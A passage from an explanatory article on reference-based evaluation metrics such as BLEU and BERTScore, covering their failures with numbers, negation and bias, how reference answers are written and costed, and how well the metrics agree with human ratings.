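| Wrong number | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Retraining largely fixed the failure on negation, so it isn't inherent to embeddings. But retraining helped little with wrong numbers, and it made the sentence embeddings even less sensitive to wrong names. Each kind of error may need its own training data, and nobody has a full list of the errors that responses to open-ended prompts can contain.

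BERTScore still handles numbers poorly in newer tests. In *FinNuE*, Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that it rates "Revenue increased by 4%" as closer to the same sentence with 40% (0.976) than with 3.56% (0.964). One reason is that the tokenizer splits "3.56" into three tokens, while "4" and "40" are one token each and the model represents them similarly. A model with extra training on financial texts did no better on the whole dataset.

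Huang and colleagues report that BERTScore was 48% accurate, close to chance, in their hardest test, which checks whether a smaller change to a number in one sentence lowers the score less than a larger change in another sentence. This test is rather harsh, because one changed token lowers the average less in a long sentence than in a short one, whatever the number is. When they compared versions of the same sentence, BERTScore ranked the closest number above the furthest in 83% to 92% of cases.

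### Social bias

Language models learn stereotypes from their training text, and a metric built on such a model can reproduce them. *BERTScore is Unfair* (2022) tests this with pairs of candidates that differ only in a word for a social group. One reference is "The carpenter made a desk for the clerk because the clerk needed a desk." The candidates replace the second "the clerk" with "she" or "he". The reference doesn't specify the clerk's gender, but BERTScore gives "she" 70 and "he" 39, on a scale where 0 and 100 are the lowest and highest scores in the dataset.

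The study covers race, gender, religion, physical appearance, age and socioeconomic status. The contrast was largest for gender, with average gaps of 7 to 21 points for the five metrics based on language models and less than 1.3 for metrics that count n-grams. The matching can show where a gap comes from, as in one example where MoverScore pairs "she" with "nurse" but "he" with "the". BLEURT had the largest average bias, which the researchers suspect comes from its training on human ratings.

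These averages ignore the direction of each gap, so they include arbitrary differences as well as stereotyped ones. BLEU's good result doesn't show that it is fair, because the reference contains neither "she" nor "he". Still, a 31-point gap over a pronoun is large enough to affect which of two answers scores higher. Using a model that other researchers had trained to be less biased reduced the problem.

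### Long answers

BERT can take at most 512 tokens, or somewhat less than 400 English words, and many chatbot answers are longer. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) explains that the model learned embeddings for only the first 512 positions in a text, and that without these embeddings it has no information about word order. If a program cuts off the rest of an answer, errors in that part don't affect the score.

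*An Investigation of Evaluation Metrics for Automated Medical Note Generation* (2023) found that 31% of the summaries in one medical dataset were over the limit. The researchers split long texts into overlapping pieces, computed embeddings for each piece and joined them before matching. Newer models also allow much longer pieces. *HOLogicBench* (2026) runs BERTScore with ModernBERT on windows of 8,192 tokens, which is enough for most answers. Because the limit depends on the model, readers cannot tell whether the metric scored the whole answer when a paper gives only the name "BERTScore".

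An incomplete answer can also escape a penalty when the whole text fits in the model's input. He et al. cut the ends off news summaries and found that BERTScore's F1 did not reliably fall. Recall fell, as it should, but precision rose and offset the drop. The researchers suggest that summaries of the same article agree more at the beginning than at the end, so cutting the end removes the words that match worst. They advise reporting precision and recall alongside F1, or giving recall more weight. They also warn against reading too much into such failures, because BLEU passed all their tests on translations yet agrees less with human ratings than the newer metrics do.

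### The condolence replies again

Embeddings somewhat improve the scoring of the two replies to the grieving dog owner. The kind reply no longer depends on sharing exact words with the reference, because "heartbreaking" and "grief" can partly match "sorry" and "loss". The cruel reply may score slightly lower, since "not" changes the embeddings of the words around it. But nearly every word in the reference still appears in the cruel reply, while the kind reply's advice to take time and be gentle has no real counterpart in the reference. Since negation lowers scores so little in the tests, the cruel reply would probably still score higher.

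A better embedding, trained on enough negations, could correctly give the cruel reply the lowest score. The kind reply would still not score high, because it offers a different sort of comfort from the reference. Even a perfect measure of meaning would penalize that difference, since the score measures similarity to one answer that somebody happened to choose.

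## Why researchers write reference answers by hand, and how it is done

Somebody has to supply the reference answer that a metric compares with the candidate. Sometimes people have already written one for another purpose. Parliaments publish their debates in several languages, so one version can serve as the reference for a machine translation of another. For dialogue, researchers can take a recorded conversation, hide the next turn and use it as the reference. For question answering, they can use a reply from a forum. These references cost little, and their writers had no stake in any model.

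A prompt usually has only one by-product reference, though. *MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) lists ten collections of questions and conversations with human answers, on subjects from online shopping to wound care. Seven of the ten have only one reference per prompt.

People on forums are also often trying to amuse each other. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) write that witty or sarcastic comments on Reddit often get more votes than informative ones. When collecting examples to train and test a chatbot, they took 70 questions from the forum AskReddit for the test set but left out the answers, because the top ones were not reliable. Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, was better, but even there they kept only top answers with a score of at least 10 and a length between 1,200 and 4,096 characters. They also removed answers in the first person, which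 is sensible for programming questions but would remove condolences such as "I am so sorry for your loss".

If there is no suitable by-product, a person can write a reference specially for the test, or a language model can.

### Why prompts come without references

A researcher who makes up the prompt "My dog died yesterday and I can't stop crying" has no answer to go with it. Prompts from a chatbot's logs come with a reply, but it is from whichever model was running at the time, and nobody has accepted it as good. The logs also don't show what the person was hoping for.

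In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how contractors wrote answers to prompts from OpenAI's customers. The researchers trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to imitate these answers. The contractors had to infer what each customer wanted, and they skipped prompts that were too unclear. Ouyang and colleagues concede that the contractors may have misread what some customers meant.

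Most references are also for tasks where the metrics already worked fairly well. Ouyang and colleagues point out that public datasets mostly cover tasks that automatic metrics can easily score, such as classification and question answering. These two made up only about 18% of their customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

### Does anyone have to write them?

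When reference answers are missing, researchers need to write them by hand only if they have chosen a reference-based metric and ruled out references from a language model.

Zhou and colleagues compared models without a reference-based metric, using 300 test prompts that had no reference answers. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, saw two models' responses to the same prompt and chose the better one or called it a tie. On a sample of 50 comparisons, the crowd workers' agreement score was 82%, with half credit when only one of two workers chose a tie. Ouyang and colleagues also relied mainly on people's preferences.

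Hand-written answers are not always used as references. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for No Robots* describes 10,000 prompts with human answers, of which 500 are set aside for testing. For evaluation, Hugging Face recommends two tests that use LLM judges (language models that grade or compare responses) and a website where people compare models' answers. It does not suggest measuring how similar a model's answers are to the 500 test answers.

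Researchers who want a reference-based metric could have a language model write references for 300 prompts in minutes. Ito and colleagues call these pseudo-references. In one translation metric they describe, a second program translates the same sentence, and part of the score depends on how close its translation is to the one being scored. The results depend heavily on the quality of the pseudo-references, so the method requires a strong model.

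Model-written references may also favour related models. A model is likely to share wording and structure with its earlier versions and with models trained on its output, so those models have an advantage unrelated to quality when they are scored against references it wrote. Hugging Face warns of a similar bias in LLM judges, where GPT-4 tends to favour models trained on the output of GPT models.

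The model's factual errors go into the references too, where they count as correct. Human writers also make mistakes, but a candidate answer from a related model is probably more likely to repeat the model's mistakes than a human writer's, and repeating them raises its score.

The main problem with using a model to write the references is that the score then measures resemblance to that model. A candidate that is better than the reference can lose points for every improvement. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if an LLM judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, no statistical correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The proof doesn't apply directly to references, but researchers who test the newest models face the same difficulty, because there may be no better model to write the references.

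These are good reasons not to use model-written references when comparing leading chatbots. They matter much less when training a small model to imitate a large one, because the goal is then to resemble the large model. A person could also correct the model's answers before they are used as references. This helps with the errors, but Hanna and Bojar's tests with corrected translations suggest that it doesn't help with the favouritism.

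### Collections of hand-written answers

The best-known collections exist mainly for training models. Their answers are demonstrations for a model to imitate, not references for scoring it.

Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023) describes how the software company Databricks created Dolly 15k by asking its 5,000 employees to write questions and answers, summaries and creative prose. Databricks wanted to train a cheaper alternative to ChatGPT. The LIMA row in the table covers only the answers that the researchers wrote themselves, because they took most of their 1,000 training examples from forums and the website wikiHow.

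| Collection | Writers | Answers | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT demonstrations | about 40 contractors | about 13,000 | Ouyang and colleagues |
| Dolly 15k | thousands of employees | over 15,000 | Databricks |
| LIMA | the researchers | 200 | Zhou and colleagues |
| No Robots | "skilled human annotators" | 10,000 | Hugging Face |

Writing the InstructGPT answers took less work than the figure suggests. Contractors often wrote one instruction with several short examples, and the researchers turned it into several training items. Half of the answers to contractors' own prompts had 18 tokens or fewer. Only about 1,500 answers, including some for validation, were for prompts from real customers, and their median length was 39 tokens.

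No Robots copies InstructGPT's mix of tasks almost exactly. For example, 4,560 of its 10,000 prompts are requests for new text, and such requests made up 45.6% of the prompts from OpenAI's customers.

Researchers could reuse the answers in Dolly 15k as references, but other people have already trained models on them. Those models may repeat the answers, which would raise their BLEU or BERTScore results.

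Collections for testing can be much smaller. Khan and Filkov (2026), in *Leveraging Language Models to Discover Evidence-Based Actions for OSS Sustainability*, wanted language models to read research papers and extract practical advice for people who run open-source software projects. Two researchers went through ten papers together and found 42 pieces of advice. With these as references, Khan and Filkov used BLEU, ROUGE-L, METEOR and BERTScore only to choose among four models and three ways of prompting them. Each reference had only one wording, and they call the scores a weak proxy for quality because the same advice can be worded in many ways. Their main evidence of quality came from people who checked a sample of 100 results.

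Before this study, Khan and Filkov had extracted advice by hand for another project, from a set of papers that included these ten. For *MORQA*, Yim and colleagues had replies from an online forum to questions about skin conditions, and they added two answers by dermatologists to each question. So researchers may write references even when some already exist, because the existing ones are unsuitable or not good enough.

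### How to write them

There is no standard procedure, but these projects and the known weaknesses of the metrics suggest one.

Researchers first decide who should write the answers. They could do it themselves, since they know what the test is for, but often one of the models being tested is their own. Crowd workers are cheaper and more varied, though they may rush. Questions about medicine or law need experts. Ouyang and colleagues screened their contractors by asking applicants to mark texts that could provoke strong negative feelings and to rank model responses, then checking how often the applicants agreed with the researchers. They also rated applicants' answers to delicate prompts from 1 to 7. The rough cutoffs were 75% agreement and a rating of 6. This kind of screening keeps out careless writers, but it also selects people who share the researchers' views.

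The writers then need instructions about length, tone and scope, because differences in any of these lower the score. Zhou and colleagues aimed for one tone throughout and began many of their answers by acknowledging the question. If references follow a pattern like this, candidates that happen to share it score higher. The fairest solution is to give the models the same instructions. If the writers have a 100-word limit, the prompt should set the same limit. Otherwise the score partly depends on whether a model happens to match the length of the references.

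The instructions also determine what counts as a good answer. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to prioritize helpfulness when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. For a risky request, these two sets of instructions could lead to very different references.

Writers shouldn't see any model's answer before writing their own. The University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation* cites a 2024 experiment in which people who saw a system's assessment first usually accepted it, even when it was wrong. Those participants were checking assessments, not writing, but a writer who has just read a fluent reply could easily borrow its structure and some of its phrases.

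Several people should answer each prompt without seeing each other's work. Khan and Filkov's two researchers worked together, which may have helped them find all the advice in a paper. But they produced only one wording for each piece of advice, so they couldn't measure how much two people's wordings would differ.

A second person then checks each answer for errors and departures from the instructions, without rewriting it in their own style. If the checker doesn't think an answer is good, it shouldn't be used as a reference.

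Independent answers also make it possible to calculate a human benchmark, which is the score that people get when the metric compares their answers with each other's. With three answers $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ to the same prompt, and $f$ as the metric, the benchmark is

$$H = \tfrac{1}{3}\Big[f(\{x_2, x_3\}, x_1) + f(\{x_1, x_3\}, x_2) + f(\{x_1, x_2\}, x_3)\Big].$$

The program scores each person's answer using the other two as references. It should score the model's answer against each of the three possible pairs of human answers and average the results. If it used all three references at once, the model would have more chances to match than the people had.

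A low $H$ means that the metric gives good answers to these prompts low similarity scores when it compares them with each other, so a model's low score is weak evidence of its quality. A model can also score above $H$ without writing better than people do, because its answers are more conventional.

Finally, researchers should publish the writers' instructions and report who the writers were and when they wrote. On the No Robots dataset card, the sections on the annotators and their process still read "More Information Needed". Ouyang and colleagues published excerpts from their instructions and say that the instructions changed during the project.

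Other researchers need the reference answers to reproduce a test's scores, but if the answers are published, later models may train on them. One solution is for the test's organisers to keep the answers private and do the scoring themselves. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) describes a competition in answering scientific questions where the organisers score all entries with ROUGE and BERTScore against a hidden set of answers.

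### Informative, emotional and creative prompts

Researchers have to tell writers whether an answer to "Why do leaves change colour?" is for a child or a biology student. They can also limit the sources writers use. Databricks told its writers not to use generative AI or any website except Wikipedia. Relying on one well-known source makes facts easier to check, but writers may copy some of its phrasing, which language models have also learned, and this would raise the models' scores.

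Instructions that define a good answer to the grieving dog owner would favor one kind of reply over others, so letting each writer respond in their own way and collecting more answers is probably better. A checker can rule out harmful replies, but can't look up whether a reply is comforting. Someone who has lost a pet may be a better judge of that than a second researcher.

Existing collections are of little help with prompts that involve sensitive content. In the InstructGPT data, 0.9% of training demonstrations are labeled as containing such content.

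For a poem about a lighthouse, the instructions can fix the form and length but should leave the content open. A checker can count the lines of a limerick, but whether it is funny is a matter of taste. Researchers can also choose existing work, as Zhou and colleagues did for their training data. They picked 150 stories, poems and other pieces by hand from the most popular posts on a creative writing forum. This saved them the writing, but the selection still reflected the taste of the forum's voters and the researchers' own. Famous poems would be a worse choice, because a model may have memorized them.

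### What it costs

Suppose a test has 300 prompts, each needs three answers, and each answer takes 15 minutes. Then

$$300 \times 3 \times 15 \text{ minutes} = 13{,}500 \text{ minutes} = 225 \text{ hours},$$

or about six weeks of full-time work. If a second person spends five minutes checking each answer, that adds 75 hours, for a total of 300. At 25 dollars an hour this comes to 7,500 dollars, and at 150 dollars an hour for doctors it comes to 45,000.

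Fifteen minutes per answer is only a guess. Many of the InstructGPT answers were short enough to write in a minute or two. Zhou and colleagues wrote only 200 answers, averaging 334 tokens, or roughly 250 words, and still call the work laborious. A good poem could take an afternoon. A large company can divide the work among more people. At 15 minutes each, 15,000 answers would take 3,750 hours, or 45 minutes per person for a staff of 5,000.

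Researchers can instead pay people to compare the models' responses. If one comparison takes three minutes, comparing two models on all 300 prompts takes 15 hours. The 300 hours needed to write the references would be enough to compare 20 pairs of models this way, and the results would measure people's preferences directly instead of estimating them from similarity to a reference. Writing references takes less work only if researchers reuse them many times, for example to test dozens of versions of a model during training.

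### Whose answers they are

When only a few people write the references, their taste becomes the standard for everyone else. Ouyang and colleagues surveyed their contractors, and of the 19 who replied, about three quarters were under 35. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest national groups, at 22% each, and 17% were American. The researchers acknowledge that InstructGPT follows the preferences of a specific group, mostly these contractors and themselves, rather than human values in general. References by three colleagues in one office would represent far fewer people.

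The effect can be strong in creative writing. *FlexMUSE* (2025) tests its writing system partly by prompting a judge to give higher scores to texts that are closer to the reference. The system scored 0.55 on ROUGE-1, while two general models, GPT-4o and GLM-4V, scored 0.19 and 0.21. But when the judge rated consistency with the context without seeing the reference, the system scored slightly lower than GLM-4V. Its large lead in ROUGE may therefore show mainly that it had learned to write in the style of the references.

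Researchers who write references often use them to test their own models, which makes this problem worse. Zhou and colleagues tried to guard against it by splitting into two groups, one to write training examples and the other to write test prompts. But they report that the groups had significant contact beforehand and that shared assumptions show in the data. Their test had no references. If it had, any phrasing habits the groups shared would have directly raised their model's scores. In Khan and Filkov's project, the same team wrote the references and chose the model. This is less of a concern because they were choosing among other people's models and had no obvious reason to favour any of them.

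Writers may also secretly use a language model. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West gave crowd workers a summarizing task and estimated, from their keystrokes and a program that detects machine-written text, that 33% to 46% of them had used one. In a follow-up study, the estimate was about 30%, and it fell by about half when the researchers asked workers not to use language models and made them harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste. These estimates date from the early days of chatbots, so the share could well be higher now. InstructGPT's contractors wrote before ChatGPT existed, so their answers are less likely than newer ones to have been written with a language model.

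Writers may use a language model to produce their answers. The researchers would then have paid for hand-written references but received some model-written ones, which bias scores towards models related to the one that wrote them. They also wouldn't know which answers were affected. Asking writers to work in a supervised room would largely prevent this, but it is expensive and rules out most crowd work.

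## How the number and quality of references change the score

In the BLEU paper, one person's translations scored 0.2571 against two references per sentence and 0.3468 against four, because the extra references gave the same translations more n-grams to match. Papineni and colleagues therefore warn against even rough comparisons between scores based on different numbers of references. Comparisons are also unreliable between two sets of equal size, since the references in one may be longer or more conventional than those in the other. If one model scores 0.30 on one laboratory's references and another scores 0.25 on a different laboratory's, we can't tell from these scores which model is better.

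Comparing systems is safer when they are all scored against the same set of references. Papineni and colleagues simulated a single-reference test by picking one of the four translations at random for each of the 40 news stories, and their five systems kept the same order. They suggest that one reference per item may be enough in a big test if the references come from different translators, so that differences in style can cancel out. The evidence is thin because the best of the five systems scored almost five times as high as the worst, and leading chatbots are much closer together. Still, researchers who can afford only one reference per prompt would do well to divide the prompts at random among several writers.

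### Scoring against several references

There are three common ways to get one score from several references. BLEU's original formula pools them, so an n-gram counts as a match if it occurs in any reference. Best-match scoring compares the candidate with each reference separately and keeps the highest score:

$$\text{score}(\hat{x}, R) = \max_{x \in R} f(x, \hat{x}),$$

where $R$ is the set of references and $f$ is the metric. Average scoring takes the mean of the separate scores instead.

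The two replies to the grieving dog owner show how much this choice matters. Suppose a researcher adds a second reference, "Grief takes time, so be gentle with yourself", which offers the same sort of comfort as the kind reply. The BLEU scores are then as follows.

| | Kind reply | Cruel reply |
|---|---|---|
| First reference only | 0 | 0.69 |
| Both references, pooled | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| Both references, best match | 0.49 | 0.69 |
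| Both references, average | 0.24 | 0.34 |

(Pooling gives the kind reply less than the best match because the reference closest to it in length is the old 17-word one, so the 13-word reply gets a brevity penalty.)

With the second reference, the kind reply no longer scores zero, but the cruel reply still scores higher every time. Adding a reference can never lower a best-match score, so the cruel reply will stay at 0.69 or above however many condolences are added. Averaging across references does lower its score, but it also lowers the kind reply's score for differing from the first reference, which the second was meant to prevent. Averaging also favours bland replies that slightly resemble every reference. Best match therefore suits open-ended prompts better, although it makes a single bad reference more harmful. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2021) point out in *REAM#* that if "I don't know"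 is one of the references, a model that replies "I don't know" gets a very high score.

### How many good answers a few references cover

How far extra references help depends on how many kinds of good answer there are. Assume that good answers to a prompt fall into 50 kinds, all equally likely, and that each reference is a random good answer. One reference misses any given kind with probability 49/50, so $n$ references all miss it with probability $(49/50)^n$. The expected share of kinds that they cover is

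$$1 - \left(\frac{49}{50}\right)^{n}.$$

Four references cover about 8% of the kinds, and 14 cover about 25%. Covering half of them takes 35 references, and covering 90% takes 114. With only three kinds, which may be closer to the truth for "Why do leaves change colour?", four references cover about 80%.

The number 50 is invented, and real answers are not equally likely. If half of all good replies to the dog owner begin with "I'm so sorry", four random references will almost certainly include at least one that does, which helps when scoring typical candidates. Covering the unusual good answers takes more references, and for a poem those may be the answers readers like most.

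### Experiments with conversation

Gupta, Mehri and colleagues tested the effect of using several references to score replies in everyday conversations in *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (2019). They cut off 1,000 test dialogues at different points to get 6,740 unfinished conversations, each with one original reply. For each conversation, a crowd worker wrote four more replies that were meant to differ from each other. Other workers rated a sample and judged 92% of the new replies and 95% of the originals appropriate.

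The researchers then took 100 conversations and collected five replies to each, four from models and one from a person. Crowd workers rated these 500 replies from 1 to 5 for appropriateness. The table shows how well the metric correlates with the ratings across all 500 replies, using best-match scoring for the five references.

| | One reference | Five references |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU up to bigrams | 0.18 | 0.29 |
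| BLEU up to 4-grams | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.29 |

Every metric improved, and some correlations doubled, but even a correlation of 0.29 is weak, because a linear fit to the metric's scores accounts for less than 9% of the variation in the ratings.

Extra references also corrected a ranking that put most of the models above people. With one reference, human replies to the whole test set had a bigram BLEU score of 0.051, lower than three of the four models, the best of which scored 0.066. With several references, people scored 0.164 and the best model 0.106. This comparison probably favors people somewhat, because the human reply was one of the four new ones, and the same worker had written most of the references it was scored against.

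In this study the correlations rose steeply up to three to five references and levelled off at around eight. Gupta and colleagues conclude that four to eight references cover the possible replies well enough, but this doesn't follow. In the example with 50 kinds of answer, eight references would cover only 15%. The correlations may have levelled off because the metrics often miss matches, or because the raters agreed only moderately with each other, and extra references can't fix either problem. Gupta and colleagues more convincingly suggest collecting more references for questions like "What did you do yesterday?" than for "Would you like to dance?"

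Gao and colleagues used up to 40 references. They took questions and posts from Chinese social media, where a single post can have up to 200 replies, and generated 14 replies to each with various models. Five people rated every generated reply. The researchers calculated the correlation between the metric's scores and the ratings across each post's 14 replies, then averaged it over 500 posts. Their figures measure how well a metric separates good replies from bad replies to the same post. Gupta and colleagues' correlations also depend on comparing replies to different conversations, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

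| References | BLEU, best match | BERTScore, best match |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.340 | 0.355 |
| 5 | 0.379 | 0.375 |
| 10 | 0.402 | 0.404 |
| 20 | 0.409 | 0.408 |
| 40 | 0.425 | 0.431 |

Going from 3 to 10 references gave about as much improvement as could be expected from this method, and the next 30 added less than 0.03. BLEU also did about as well as BERTScore. With enough human replies for comparison, matching exact words seems to lose little, perhaps because at least one reply usually contains the candidate's words.

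Pooled BLEU did not improve as the researchers added good references. They suggest that the formula is unsuitable because it was designed for whole test sets. Pooling may also give too much credit to replies pieced together from common phrases in different references.

The correlations fell when Gao and colleagues added five bad references (replies to unrelated posts) to five good ones. They also trained a model to choose useful references, but the benefit is doubtful. The ten references it chose for BERTScore gave a correlation of 0.389, slightly less than the 0.404 for ten random ones.

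### Other tasks

*BEAMetrics* (Scialom and Hill, 2021) compared using one reference with using all available references on tasks from translation to answering questions about pictures. Only six of its eleven datasets show any difference between the two conditions. The correlations below are with human ratings of whether each output was correct.

| Task | BLEU, one | BLEU, all | BERTScore, one | BERTScore, all |
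|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplifying sentences | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Captioning pictures (Pascal50s) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Captioning pictures (Flickr8k) | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Describing data in words | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Summarising news | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Answering questions about pictures | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

More references helped most with simplification and captions, where the sentence or picture limits what a good output can contain. They hardly helped with news summaries. BLEU got slightly worse for questions about pictures, which often require outside knowledge, and ROUGE-1 fell from 0.70 to 0.64 on descriptions of data. So extra references are usually worth having, but they may not improve a particular metric on a given task.

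### Better references

Replacing a poor reference can matter more than adding another. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023) found that the references in two popular collections of news summaries were so poor that they made language models difficult to study. The researchers hired freelance writers to summarise the articles as if for a newsletter, and crowd workers rated a sample of 100. The crowd workers judged 93% of the freelancers' summaries faithful to the article, compared with 64% of the original references. On a five-point scale for coherence, the freelancers' summaries scored 4.39 and the original references 3.59. According to *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025), the 2023 study also showed that metrics agree significantly better with human preferences when they use high-quality summaries as references.

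For translation, the most accurate references are not always the most useful. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, started from the observation that human translators tend to follow the word order and phrasing of the original, a style known as translationese. A reference in this style gives an advantage to systems that also translate phrase by phrase. The researchers commissioned a second set of English–German translations and asked linguists to reword both sets as much as possible without changing the meaning. (When they had asked simply for a paraphrase, the linguists changed very little.)

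In the next table, the accuracy column gives people's ratings of the references on a scale of 0 to 100. The last column is Kendall's tau between BLEU's ranking of 22 translation systems and the human ranking.

| References | Accuracy | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Original translation | 85.3 | 0.72 |
| Second translation | 86.7 | 0.76 |
| Original, reworded | 81.8 | 0.79 |
| Second, reworded | 80.8 | 0.77 |
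| Best-rated of the four for each sentence | 95.3 | 0.79 |
| Both translations, pooled | | 0.75 |
| All four, pooled | | 0.75 |

The reworded references got lower ratings for accuracy, but BLEU ranked the systems better with them. Freitag and colleagues suspect that the ratings partly reflect how hard it is to check a translation whose structure differs from the original's. The rise in tau from 0.72 to 0.79 means that only about eight more of the 231 pairs of systems were ordered correctly, but it included an important change near the top of the ranking. Among the best seven systems, the one people liked most had the second-lowest BLEU score with the original references and the highest with the reworded ones. On the previous year's test set, rewording raised tau from 0.75 to 0.91.

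The matching 4-grams help explain this. With the standard references, the winning system's most common match was the German for "he said" with its punctuation, which occurred 28 times. With the reworded references, the most common matches were phrases such as "Wheeling, West Virginia". These matches depend more on the content, but they are rarer, so the BLEU scores fell from about 44 to about 15.

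Human references can also be wrong. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, looked at recent editions of the WMT translation competition, where experts had marked errors in the references as well as in the machine translations. The human reference came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023 but in none of the three in 2024. Depending on the year and language pair, between 19% and 87% of reference segments had at least one error.

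To find out what such errors do, Kim and colleagues damaged good references in seven ways and scored the same machine translations against both versions. For five kinds of damage, including typing errors and added sentences, the ranking of nine systems hardly changed. Their main result concerns swapped names, such as "Pablo Picasso" for "Vicente Siso". They report that BERTScore scored 95% of translations higher when the reference had the wrong name, and that the character-based metric chrF rose by 43 points out of 100 on average. This is hard to believe, because changing a name in the reference removes a match and leaves the other words as they were, so it should slightly lower the score of a correct translation. One possible explanation is that the altered references were accidentally based on the machine translations themselves.

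A smaller test in the same paper used real errors from an English–German test set with two human references. The researchers scored 288 faultless segments from one reference against the other. The average chrF score was 59.9 where the second reference was also faultless and 52.2 where it had an error. Some of this gap must come from harder sentences, since a metric that did not use the faulty reference also gave lower scores.

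### References written by language models

In *Not All Metrics Are Guilty*, Tang, Lu and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3.5 to reword each human reference in ten ways, for example by changing the sentence structure or using less formal language. They then scored each output against the reference it matched best. In one example, a good translation of a sentence about favourite fruits scored 0.014 on BLEU with the original reference and 0.251 after they added three rewordings. They report that the added references improved agreement with human ratings for translation, summaries and picture captions.

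Rewording one answer adds new wording but no new content. This is fine for translation, where the content is fixed, but it helps much less with open-ended prompts. If good answers fall into 50 equally likely kinds, one reference and ten rewordings of it still cover one kind, or 2%, while eleven independent references would cover about 20%. With ten versions of "I am so sorry for your loss" as references, the kind reply's advice to the dog owner would still have no match. Even the wording may not vary much. Tang and colleagues found that the average distance between the embeddings of the rewordings rose only from 0.032 with a plain request to paraphrase to 0.049 with their ten instructions. Some of those instructions, such as changing the tone, could also spoil a condolence.

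A model can instead write the reference from scratch. *LLMs Are Not Scorers* (2025) does this for each sentence to be translated, and points out that the prompt can then specify the tone or terminology. In the largest recent test, *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) made references for the 2026 edition of WMT, which had no human references for ten of its language pairs. Seven models translated 3,277 documents, and a program chose one translation of each using metrics that need no reference. At first the program picked translations in the wrong language for about 145 documents, often fluent Russian instead of Kazakh, so the researchers added a penalty for this.

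Researchers compared model-written references with human translations for 1,363 segments. They used chrF to rank 30 translation systems against each set of references, then compared the rankings with human ratings. Kendall's tau was 0.83 for the model-written references and 0.82 for the human ones, so the model-written references were as good for ranking translation systems.

One exception was GPT-5.5, which had written 23% of the references. It got the highest chrF score of any system against them, although it came eighth in human ratings. It probably gained from being scored partly against its own wording. Kanojia and colleagues published the origin of every reference, so other researchers can leave out those written by a model they are testing.

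For open-ended questions, a language model can also condense many human answers into one reference. In February 2026, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues did this in *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions*, using questions posted on the forum AskReddit in September 2025. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, summarised the replies to each question, and the researchers compared four models' answers with the summaries. Removing refusals left 11,515 questions in their dataset, RECOM.

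| Model | BLEU, single words | BERTScore F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 0.57% | 83.29% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.71% | 83.33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.58% | 84.03% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.17% | 84.83% |

The highest BLEU score is 13 times the lowest, while the BERTScore values lie within about 1.5 points of each other. BERTScore varies little from answer to answer, so even a small difference can be large relative to that variation. In standard deviations, the gap between Mistral and Gemma is 1.43 for BLEU and 0.91 for BERTScore, and both count as large. Llama has the highest BLEU score against reference summaries that it generated itself, but Mistral has a higher BERTScore than Llama. Without human ratings, we can't tell which ranking is right.

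The references are also odd because they summarize human replies instead of answering the questions. Asked for the strangest unsolved mystery, Gemma named the disappearance of Amelia Earhart, which is a good answer. It scored 0.27% on BLEU because the reference, which begins "The replies present various enigmatic cases", mentions the pyramids, the Bermuda Triangle and a missing TV remote. The answer and the reference have different content, but Krishnappa and colleagues treat them as the same meaning in different words. Using each human reply as a separate reference and taking the best match would at least have compared answers with answers, although someone would first have had to remove the jokes.

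## Conversation, emotional support and creative writing: agreement with human ratings

Researchers can check a metric against human ratings answer by answer, or they can average both sets of scores for each system and compare the averages. The choice matters because a metric can be almost useless for judging single answers and still rank systems well.

Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel (2024), in *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?*, define both versions. Let $m_{ij}$ be the metric's score for system $j$'s answer to prompt $i$, and let $h_{ij}$ be the human rating. The overall correlation uses every pair $(m_{ij}, h_{ij})$. The system-level correlation uses only the averages over the $N$ prompts:

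$$\bar{m}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} m_{ij}, \qquad \bar{h}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} h_{ij}.$$

Suppose that the quality of the systems varies with a variance of 1, and that every rating and every score equals the system's quality plus its own random error with variance $v$. The expected correlations are then roughly

$$r_{\text{overall}} = \frac{1}{1+v}, \qquad r_{\text{system}} = \frac{1}{1+v/N}.$$

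With $v = 24$ and 96 prompts, the overall correlation is 0.04 and the system-level correlation is 0.80. The scores in this example contain no information about which of a system's answers are its best, but a little about which system wrote the answer. Averaging each system's scores over the prompts removes most of the error that hides this information.

A high system-level correlation is enough for judging which of two models is better on average, but not for picking out bad replies or rewarding single replies during training. The correlation is also unreliable when a study has only a few systems, like the five in the original BLEU test.

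Many of the figures below are rank correlations, which use only the order of the scores.

### Conversation

In the best-known test on conversation, from 2016, Liu and colleagues took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from a help forum for Ubuntu, an operating system. Each conversation had five possible replies: one drawn at random from elsewhere in the data, three chosen or written by models, and one written by a person. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated how appropriate each reply was, from 1 to 5, and the researchers excluded two who agreed too little with the rest. The table gives rank correlations over the 100 replies in each set.

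| Metric | Twitter | Ubuntu |
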